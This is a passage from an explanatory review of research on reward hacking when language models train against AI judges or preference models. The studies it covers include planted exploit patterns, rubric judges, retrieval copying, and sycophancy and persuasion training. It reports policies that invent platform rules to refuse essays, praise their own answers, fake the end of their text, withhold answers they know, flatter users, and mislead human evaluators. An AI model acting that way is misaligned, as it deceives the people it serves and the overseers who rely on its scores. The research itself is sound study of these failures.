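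The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced these patterns on its own in only 19 of about 175,000 answers, so Lyu and colleagues planted them by fine-tuning the policy on its own correct answers with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three seeds so that a pattern's frequency didn't depend on how readily judges accepted it. They then trained the policies with GRPO for 300 steps. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of test answers that used it successfully had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two checks in a row.

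A policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern to rise sharply was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often rose first in 6 of the 12, and the pattern that the policy wrote most often rose first in 2. In five runs, the first pattern to rise ranked highest on neither measure. Exposure also predicted the timing fairly well. Doubling it roughly halved the number of steps before the exploit appeared, as one would expect if a policy needs to receive a certain number of rewards for a pattern before adopting it.

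The twelve successes are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because all twelve runs began from just three fine-tuned policies. Lyu and colleagues ran a better test with six further runs, each with its own starting policy and only two planted patterns, and recorded their predictions beforehand. They chose the patterns so that exposure would disagree with one of the two simple rules. In one run, the policy wrote the first pattern in 2.1% of its answers and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, while the second had rates of 0.6% and 90%. Exposure was 3.3 for the first pattern and 1.4 for the second, so the first was predicted to take off at about step 82, with a range from 44 to 153. It took off at step 60. In all six runs, the predicted pattern took off within the predicted range. In four other runs, a program blocked one pattern, as a developer's patch might, and exposure correctly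 predicted which pattern would take off next in three of them.

The prediction holds only for the first exploit. GRPO rewards an answer for doing better than the others in its group, and once the winning pattern fills most of a group, the group's average is close to that pattern's acceptance rate. After that, only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can spread. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the pattern that the judge accepted more often started later and had replaced the original winner by step 300. A long training run may therefore end with the policy exploiting the judge's worst flaw, as long as the policy still occasionally produces answers that exploit it.

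A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not help with these predictions. One judge was 97.9% accurate, and policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was fine-tuned from was 93.3% accurate, and policies exploited that one in only one run of three. Wang found that better judges held up better, but the two studies concern different errors. Wang's policies fooled judges with ordinary wrong solutions, which are the errors AUC measures. Lyu and colleagues' policies used answers with no working in them, which rarely appear in accuracy tests, so a judge can do well on those tests and still be fooled by such answers.

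The main reason for caution is that the patterns were planted. Three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps, and in the main seeded runs the patterns had replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Some recent judges also seem largely free of these flaws. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems, so Lyu and colleagues did not train against it. Their results show what happens once a policy produces a pattern at a certain rate, but not how a policy would come to produce it without planting, or how to calculate exposure for a flaw not yet listed.

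Plausible wrong answers occur without being planted. Zhou uses a risk score that multiplies the share of answers that are wrong by the share of those wrong answers that the judge accepts, which amounts to exposure with all wrong answers treated as one pattern. For Qwen3-4B before training, this was 0.79 × 0.65 = 0.51. In a batch of 256 answers, that would mean about 130 rewarded errors at every step, whereas every exploit in Lyu and colleagues' main runs began from fewer than ten or so. In Wang's first eight pairings, the risk score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with how badly the judge was eventually fooled, compared with 0.76 for AUC. Eight pairings are too few to say which measure is better, but it seems sensible to include the policy's error rate as well as the judge's.

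### Why hard problems make exploitation easier

Lyu and colleagues sorted the training problems by how often the untrained policy solved them. It was right 17% of the time on the hard set and 76% on the easy set. In seven of 12 comparisons with the same judge and starting policy, a pattern spread only on the hard problems. No policy exploited anything on the easy set, even where a pattern's exposure was several times higher than the level needed for exploitation on the hard set.

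GRPO's way of scoring a group explains much of this. If a share q of a group of eight answers gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the normalised reward of each accepted answer, called its advantage, is:

√(7 × (1 − q) ÷ (8 × q))

An accepted answer has an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only one of the eight in its group that the judge accepts, and 0.54 if the judge accepts six. On a hard problem, most honest attempts fail, so an exploit that passes may be the only rewarded answer in its group, and the update then strongly reinforces it. In the first ten steps, an accepted answer on the hard problems had about 2.6 times the advantage of one on the easy problems.

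Training on easy problems can even make a policy use an exploit less. For example, a pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time does much better than average on hard problems, where the judge accepts about 20% of all answers. On easy problems, where the judge accepts about 64%, the same pattern does slightly worse than an honest attempt, so GRPO makes it less common. Lyu and colleagues built a second score on this difference. It separated the exploited patterns from the rest somewhat better than exposure did, mostly because it avoided exposure's false alarms on easy problems. However, the hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not be the only difference in the comparison.

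With a strong judge, a policy can still improve when trained on hard problems. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* includes a run on 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed. The judge became overconfident, giving the policy's answers an average 28% probability of being correct when 17% were. The policy still improved by 1.9 points on MATH500, to 74.1%. It reached 75.3% when the answer key supplied the reward on the same problems, but the difference between the two scores could be chance.

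## Training on open-ended tasks, where no answer key exists

For tasks without an answer key, such as writing an essay or giving medical advice, researchers usually track a policy's progress with a gold judge, a stronger judge that isn't used to compute the reward.

### A stronger judge in place of the truth

This design goes back to the reward-model experiments of Gao and colleagues. In newer versions, the judges are language models. The gold judge scores a collection of answers, smaller judges learn to reproduce its scores, and a policy trains against one of the smaller judges. The gold judge periodically scores the policy's answers, but the policy never receives those scores as rewards.

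Let J be the training judge's average score for the policy's answers, G the gold judge's average score, and T the score that the answers deserve. Then:

J − T = (J − G) + (G − T)

The experiment measures only J − G, the gap between the small judge's score and the gold judge's. If J rises while G falls, the policy has very likely learned to exploit the small judge. If both rise, the gold judge's own error, G − T, may still have grown, so somebody has to read the answers to check.

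### Judges that reason before they score

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) from Meta and Yale used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. It scored about 164,000 answers to general instructions on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict these scores. Some of these small judges learned to give a score immediately. Others learned to write out reasoning like the gold judge's before scoring, and were then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's.

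The researchers trained three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) against these judges with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. Most policies trained against judges that scored immediately eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. Their gold scores rose and then fell, whatever the size of the judge, though with a larger judge the fall generally came later and the peak was higher. With the largest judge, the researchers also penalised the policy for moving away from its starting point, but none of the four penalty weights they tested prevented the fall.

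Policies trained with the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also came close to the maximum training score, but their gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. When the reasoning judge had only 1.7 billion parameters, the policies' gold scores still fell.

The judges' agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers would not have predicted these results. The table shows that agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 100 is perfect.

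| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, immediate score, with criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasons, but never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Similar to immediate scoring |
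| 8B, reasons, but never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Similar to immediate scoring |
| 8B, trained on very short reasoning (about 43 tokens) | 79.9 | Severe hacking |
| 8B, trained on medium reasoning (about 200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better, but mostly below full reasoning |

The 4-billion-parameter judge trained on the gold judge's reasoning agreed with the gold judge slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter judge did, yet the policies trained with it ended with much higher scores from the gold judge. Reasoning made little difference unless the small judge had learned from the gold judge's reasoning. That training may have made the small judge better at telling good answers from bad ones. It may also have passed on the gold judge's blind spots, in which case a policy that learned to fool the small judge would fool the gold judge too.

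### What the high-scoring answers contained

When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the Llama policy had learned to refuse. Asked for a 350-word essay on the habits a person should change to become successful, it declined, citing a platform rule against such essays that it had made up to fit the request. It then added an assessment praising the refusal, laid out as if the answer had already ended. The gold judge accepted the rule as real and gave the answer 9 out of 9.

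The policy used this strategy consistently in the 100 answers the researchers inspected. The judging prompt already contained a warning about answers written to obtain a high score, and adding warnings against this particular pattern didn't help. The training run was successful by the gold judge's scores, even though a user would not have received an essay.

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. On creative writing, the policy scored 89.6%, just above DeepSeek-R1 and just below OpenAI's o3. On a set of harder, mostly technical prompts, it scored 39.1%, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 27.4%. GPT-4.1 had no part in training either the judge or the policy, so inheritance from the gold judge can't fully explain the strategy's success. The two Qwen policies did worse on this benchmark.

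In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter judges to pick the better of two answers. The judge that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge on 94.8% of pairs, and the one that answered immediately on 90.0%. The rewards were win rates within each group, which can't show overall progress, so the researchers also compared the Llama policy's answers with GPT-4o's. As before, training with the immediate judge led to hacking, and training with the reasoning judge led to high gold scores.

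| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained on the pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained on the scoring judge (4B, reasoning) | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

These Arena-Hard scores include a correction for style. Without it, the pairwise policy scored 99.2% and 97.2%, higher than any other model in the comparison. The correction lowered its scores by only 8 to 11 points, probably because the policy relied mainly on things other than style. Its answers included repeated claims about their own quality and false signs that the text had ended. They also restated the user's request with extra requirements that the policy's answer met and the rival's might not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and therefore preferred the policy's answer.

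Restating the request in this way seems particularly suited to comparisons, since an answer can win by making the other one look worse. But the experiment doesn't show that comparisons are easier to exploit in general. It used only one policy and one size of judge, because training with comparisons took about six times as long as training with scores.

The steep rise in gold scores came only after hundreds of steps. Most of the previous section's GRPO runs that were audited with answer keys ended by step 300, so they may have been too short to reveal a strategy that takes this long to find.

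### Rubrics and what they leave out

A rubric replaces the overall verdict with a list of criteria written for each prompt, which the judge checks one at a time. A rubric for a medical question might require the answer to name a drug's main side effect and advise the patient to see a doctor if it occurs. This should make it harder for an answer to win by making a good general impression.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with this kind of reward. One set of runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The other used gpt-oss-120b, the same model that served as the gold judge in the Meta and Yale study. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the same answers against the same criteria. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated:

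exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions, so by the end about two-thirds of the medical policy's new credit was for criteria that no panel member thought it had met. On science questions, the rate rose from 63% to 75%. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. When GPT-4o-mini judged larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, on the medical questions, the rate rose in the same way.

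Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only 10.3% of medical criteria. The error rate is much higher among newly credited criteria, probably because they include many borderline cases where a small change in the answer can change the judge's verdict. A judge's average error can therefore greatly understate the error in the credit a policy gains during training.

The judges made similar mistakes throughout. They gave credit for criteria that had several parts when the answer covered only some of the parts, inferred claims that the answer didn't make, and accepted a related point in place of the required one. GPT-5.4 classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, and each kind of mistake accounted for about a third of them. The stronger judge made about one-seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

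Training with the stronger judge didn't make up for what the rubric left out. Strong judges still preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model when they judged without it. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this is because their rubrics mainly reward the presence of particular content. A longer answer with more claims can then satisfy more criteria, and a false claim loses no points unless the rubric's author anticipated it. The evidence for this explanation is correlational.

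To see how such hacking starts, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge known biases. (This Wang isn't the researcher who ran the grade-school experiments.) They trained Qwen3-4B with the reward:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if a second judge found a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed layout. The researchers tested each on instruction-following and medical prompts. In six of the eight settings, the policy learned to produce the feature while its rubric score levelled off or fell. The policy did not learn the feature in the other two settings, and the researchers think it was too rare for the policy to discover in time.

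Hacking began anywhere between step 68 and step 478. It tended to begin later when the feature had appeared more often in poor answers than in good ones during the first 60 steps. The clearest case was self-praise, whose odds of appearing were only a little over half as high in good answers as in poor ones. With both kinds of prompt, hacking through self-praise took more than 450 steps to begin. GRPO may explain the delay, because a feature that usually comes with a low rubric score loses part of the advantage from its bonus. The exposure measure from the previous section counts how often a judge rewards a pattern but ignores the quality of the rest of the answer. With only six runs, the relationship is tentative.

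The results depend a lot on the benchmark. IFBench measures how well a model follows instructions, and HealthBench scores medical answers against rubrics written for each question.

| Training prompts | Model | Test close to the training task | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Before training | 31.7 (IFBench) | 10.3 |
| | Trained without the added bias | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| | Trained with the self-praise bonus | 23.7 | 10.5 |
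| Medical | Before training | 42.8 (HealthBench) | 10.3 |
| | Trained without the added bias | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| | Trained with the self-praise bonus | 36.1 | 8.5 |

In the instruction-following runs, the self-praising model scored almost ten points lower on IFBench than the model trained without the bias, but two points higher on Arena-Hard. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's judge shares some of the preferences the self-praising model learned to satisfy. The rubric score without the bonus is only a reference judge's assessment, so the experiment can't detect flaws that this judge already had.

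### Answers copied from their sources

Search assistants often retrieve passages from documents and write an answer based on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A natural reward is the share of the answer's sentences that the passages support. A small language model trained only for this check can judge each sentence, so the task needs no answer key.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, found that policies earn this reward by copying. A sentence taken word for word from a passage is nearly always supported by it, whereas a sentence the model writes itself may not be. If a share ρ of sentences is copied, and the passages support a share c of the copied sentences and a share a of the others, then:

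reward = a + ρ × (c − a)

In one set of human-labelled answers, the passages failed to support 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves and 1.9% of those they copied. At those rates, a model that copies 40% of its sentences scores 0.92, and one that copies 80% scores 0.96, even if its own sentences are no more reliable. Copying more to raise the score is reward hacking but not judge hacking, because the checking model makes no mistake when it accepts a copied sentence.

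The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B in several ways and tested it on ASQA, a set of questions that call for answers of a few sentences. The last column shows how well the answers covered the short facts expected for each question. "Empty sentences" are those the checking model accepts based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected facts |
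|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with a penalty for moving from the starting point | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

Every method raised the reward and lowered the coverage of expected facts. With a penalty for copying, the policy still avoided unsupported sentences, but now by refusing almost two-thirds of the questions and writing mostly empty sentences when it answered.

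GRPO contributes to the problem by giving every sentence in an answer the same advantage. In samples from the untrained models, it would have reinforced 72% of the copied sentences whose probability it changed, and 75.5% of the supported sentences that the models had written themselves, so the update treats the two almost alike. Pham and colleagues changed the reward to credit only supported, informative sentences in the model's own words, and compared individual sentences instead of whole answers. In all 20 combinations of model and test set, the trained models wrote more supported sentences of their own, with a median increase of 46%. This suggests that the original reward largely caused the copying.

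### How a judge's preferences become habits

A judge's slight preference can become a fixed habit in the policy, and length was an early example. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with three rounds of DPO, using a reward model that had learned from GPT-4's rankings. The model's answers grew from an average of about 1,400 characters to 5,600, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's, and included meaningless repetition. The model won 57.6% of comparisons with GPT-4, or 45.5% after a correction for length. The corrected figure had been 17.7% before training, so length explained part of the apparent gain but not most of it, at least as judged by GPT-4.

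More recent judges sometimes prefer shorter answers, and policies trained on their verdicts can make answers too short. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to write short Chinese essays that sound less like machine output. The judge preferred the shorter text in 68% of the pairs on which it gave consistent verdicts. After DPO on 240 of these pairs, the median essay shrank from 237 characters to 75, although the prompts asked for about 300.

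Qian then trained only on pairs whose lengths differed by at most 30 characters, and the essays still came out much shorter than before training. The judge probably favoured a conversational style, and conversational texts tend to be brief, so training could still shorten the essays even when the texts in each pair were about the same length. Adding a training term that directly raised the probability of the preferred texts restored some of the length. These results come from one small model and one judge.

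Developers can cause a similar collapse when they try to control length themselves. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes three length rewards tried on a model built for Indian languages. Rewarding the shortest reasoning led the policy to stop reasoning. Penalising reasoning that was longer or shorter than a target length shortened it by 60% and lowered the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, by more than 25 points. The developers settled on a penalty that applied in only one direction.

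A habit can also affect which questions a policy answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". These questions have an answer key, so the study could detect losses that would be hard to see on open-ended tasks. An answer scored 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if the judge rejected it, while "I don't know" scored 0.5. At its normal setting, the judge accepted so many wrong answers that the policies learned to answer everything. The researchers therefore made the judge stricter, so that it accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

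Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama-3.1-8B got 12 of these right, but the strict judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. After training, the model replied "I don't know" when asked for the capital of the Roman Empire. It gave the same reply for 98% of the 187 former states whose capitals it had known before, none of which appeared in training. It still named nearly all present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused, so it had learned to withhold answers it still knew.

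The judge gave "Rome" a 96% probability of being the correct capital of the Roman Republic, but the strict setting required more than 98%. Strictness alone explains some of the refusals, since an answer key with enough random rejections to produce the same overall refusal rate still led Llama to refuse 50% of the former-state capitals. To isolate the effect of the 12 verdicts, Yue and Vance took a more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did, and changed only its verdicts on those 12 answers. Llama refused 5% of the unseen former-state capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers and 90% when it rejected them all.

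A developer watching accuracy and refusal rates would not have noticed this. Policies trained with the judges refused about as many questions they could have answered as policies trained under random rejections did, but their refusals were concentrated in particular categories. Using a majority vote of five judges caused almost the same loss, because the judges shared the doubt about former states.

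Mistakes about individual answers carried over to new questions much less. When a lenient judge rewarded a wrong answer, the policy memorised it for that question, but only 9% of the effect appeared on new questions. The form of an answer carried over readily, and in all eight runs with a grader that rewarded long answers, the policy also wrote longer answers to new questions. A policy can apply a preference to a new question only if it can detect the relevant feature there, such as the type of question or the style of its own answer. Length, self-praise and unwarranted refusals may spread so easily because a policy can use them on almost any prompt.

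### What gold judges, people and partial answer keys can establish

A panel is a better stand-in for the truth than a single gold judge, but its accuracy on ordinary answers is only limited evidence that it is reliable. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each member of their panel with human graders, using a measure that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. The members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100, which is roughly the level of agreement among human graders. In the same study, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the panel on about 92% of criteria before training. Yet the same model gave top marks to refusals that cited invented rules.

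People can judge usefulness more directly, and they need few examples to spot a glaring failure. Reading 100 answers was enough to expose the refusal strategy that had fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Small improvements are harder to confirm. Qian estimates that if people prefer the new model's text 70% of the time, about 60 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the preference. For a 60% preference, the estimate is 300, although a standard calculation gives closer to 200. Qian's tests with human raters had only 24 and 16 pairs, enough to detect a preference of about 85% or more.

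Human readers can also miss a loss that affects only a few questions. Capitals of former states made up 17 of the 750 training questions in the experiment on refusals, so a random sample of 100 would contain two or three. A reader might see nothing unusual in two extra replies of "I don't know".

A partial answer key checks some of what an answer should contain, such as the expected facts in ASQA, and persuasive wording can't change the result. In the copying experiment, it showed that answers had lost content while the reward approached 100%. It can't show that an answer is good overall, because an answer could include every expected fact and also make false claims.

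Partial keys can also provide evidence that training against a judge has worked. The Indian-language model's developers sampled 16 answers per prompt, arranged them in a ring, and had a judge compare each answer with its neighbours. This took 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair, and each answer appeared once first and once second to cancel out position bias. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports that the model beat an earlier version by 13.2 points on LiveCodeBench (programming problems), 8.8 on MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions) and 2.7 on mathematics.

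A policy can't raise those scores by pleasing a judge, so the gains suggest that pairwise training can improve how well a model solves problems. The judge may not account for all of the gains, though, because the reward also discouraged repetition and the use of the wrong script. The developers evaluated the model after only 20 steps to limit drift, and they report regressions, which were still present later in training.

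## When flattery or persuasion wins the comparison

People often state an opinion when they ask a question, and an answer can win a comparison by agreeing with them. It can also win by sounding more confident or better supported than its rival. If the judge even slightly favors either quality, training on the winning answers makes that quality more common.

### How selection amplifies a slight preference

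Suppose a user states a wrong answer and asks for confirmation. The policy agrees 20% of the time and otherwise corrects the user, and the evaluator prefers agreement to correction in 55% of comparisons (invented figures). A reward model fitted to those choices would score agreement higher by ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or 0.20. If training maximises this reward but penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, the result is:

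new odds of agreement = old odds × exp(s × 0.20)

Here s is the strength of optimisation, which increases as developers weaken the penalty. Agreement rises from 20% to 23% when s is 1, to about 40% when s is 5 and to 65% when s is 10. Training has little to amplify if the policy hardly ever agrees at the start. If agreement starts at 1%, setting s to 5 raises it only to 2.7%.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the general rule for answers that vary in quality. Optimisation makes agreement more common if agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(s × reward) than corrections do, where s is the strength of optimisation. As s increases, that average depends more on the few highest-scoring answers, so stronger optimisation can make agreement rise where weaker optimisation made it fall. For example, suppose 20% of answers initially agree. Every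 correction scores 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually persuasive, scores 2. Agreeing answers score lower on average, and a strength of 0.5 reduces their share to 19%. A strength of 3 instead raises it to 70%, and nearly all of those answers are the persuasive kind.

Developers can also sample several answers and keep the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. Only the ranking matters, so a tiny difference in score can have a large effect. If every agreeing answer scores slightly above every correction, a policy that agrees in 20% of its samples returns an agreeing answer 59% of the time with four samples and 97% with sixteen.

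Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions on which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. They had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then applied best-of-N to ordinary answers from another model. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others.

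Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater might prefer agreement because it seems more supportive or because the rater shares the user's mistaken belief. They expect the second problem to be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but did not test this. An AI judge can also share the user's misconception, even though it is not the user.

### What preference models learned from people

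An earlier study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), found the slight preference in human choices. It analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also tended to prefer truthful answers.

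Sharma and colleagues then tested the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. This preference model had learned from human choices about helpfulness and AI choices about harmlessness. They collected 266 misconceptions and produced a flattering reply to each by taking the best of 4,096 samples, so the flattery was unusually strong. The preference model scored the flattering reply above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Part of that margin may reflect the flattering replies' greater detail. Corrections that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the flattering reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering reply still won 45% of the time.

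Crowd-workers had similar trouble. They usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up.

Optimising against the Claude 2 preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers made a model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes, and its feedback on users' work depended more on whether they said they liked it. These results fit Shapira and colleagues' finding that whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the prompts and the strength of optimisation.

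### Wrong answers that convince people

A policy can also mislead an evaluator who has expressed no opinion. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning makes wrong answers more convincing to people. One 7-billion-parameter policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and another of the same size wrote programs. Paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run.

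For the questions, the reward came from one of two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chat preferences. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
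|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. With the first reward, the evaluators ended up doing worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. According to the evaluators' comments, the trained policies invented or selected evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read.

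This evidence concerns human evaluators, but it resembles what Zhou found with AI judges on grade-school mathematics. The policy learned to satisfy an automatic reward and also became better at convincing people, even though the evaluators' verdicts were never used in training. However, the result depends on the time limits. People working without a time limit had set the correct answers to the reading questions, so careful readers could still tell right from wrong.

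### Sycophancy before preference training

Comparisons may amplify sycophancy, but they may not be its only source. Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) looked for the source by testing 13 saved versions of open models, from the base model, which only continues text, to the released assistant.

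Counting how often a model changes its answer can be misleading, because the count depends on both how much a suggestion moves the model and how strongly the model preferred its original answer. Yao and colleagues measure both in log-odds. If a model prefers its answer by 2 units and a user's claim reduces that preference by 1.5, the model keeps its answer. The same reduction would make a model switch if it had started with a preference of only 1 unit.

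The models showed two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more when the claim came from a professor than from someone unreliable. Base models seldom abandoned an answer just because the user objected, but every post-trained version did so more often than its base. When the objection named another answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones, which looks more like compliance than a response to evidence.

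Some of those post-trained versions had learned only from example conversations, before any preference training, so comparisons can't be the whole cause. Yao and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which models' tendency to give in to objections grew mainly during preference training. Their own results come from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answering multiple-choice questions. Still, if base models already defer to users, later training could amplify that tendency.

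Most of these tests show when a model agrees, but not how users perceive its agreement. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticise the field for not measuring human perception. A reply that a benchmark counts as sycophantic may seem to a user like flattery, politeness or an honest mistake.

### Competing for a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B with persuasion as the only objective in *Moloch's Bargain*. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou prompted the models to stay faithful to the source.

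In this self-comparison, the model wrote two messages for each source text, and a separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, chose between them without seeing the source. It played 20 audience members, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and in each role picked the product it would buy, the candidate it would vote for or the post it would like.

El and Zou used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the message that most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning that led to it, and discards the losing message. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of both messages. The comments can show which part of a pitch worked, unlike a vote alone. Each run went through 1,024 source texts once.

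The researchers tested the trained models against their untrained versions on 1,024 new texts per task. GPT-4o then checked each message, alongside its source, for specific problems. In the paper's summary, a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation.

The two numbers in each pair are on different scales. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so 6.3% means the trained model won 56.3% of its contests. The increases in harm are relative to starting rates that were mostly low. The table gives the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged. Its win-rate column lists rejection fine-tuning (RFT) first and text feedback (TFB) second.

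| Task and problem | Model | Win rate above 50% | Flagged before training | After RFT | After TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: deceptive claims | Qwen | +0.1 / +0.5 | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | +6.3 / +5.9 | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections: added numbers | Qwen | +2.4 / +3.0 | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | +4.2 / +4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Elections: populist language | Qwen | +2.4 / +3.0 | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
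| | Llama | +4.2 / +4.9 | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Social media: added numbers | Qwen | +5.4 / +7.5 | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | +2.8 / +2.4 | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | Qwen | +5.4 / +7.5 | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | +2.8 / +2.4 | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

Only the social media pair comes from a single run, Qwen with text feedback. The sales pair combines Llama's gain from rejection fine-tuning with its increase in deception from text feedback. The elections pair combines Llama's gain with Qwen's increase in disinformation.

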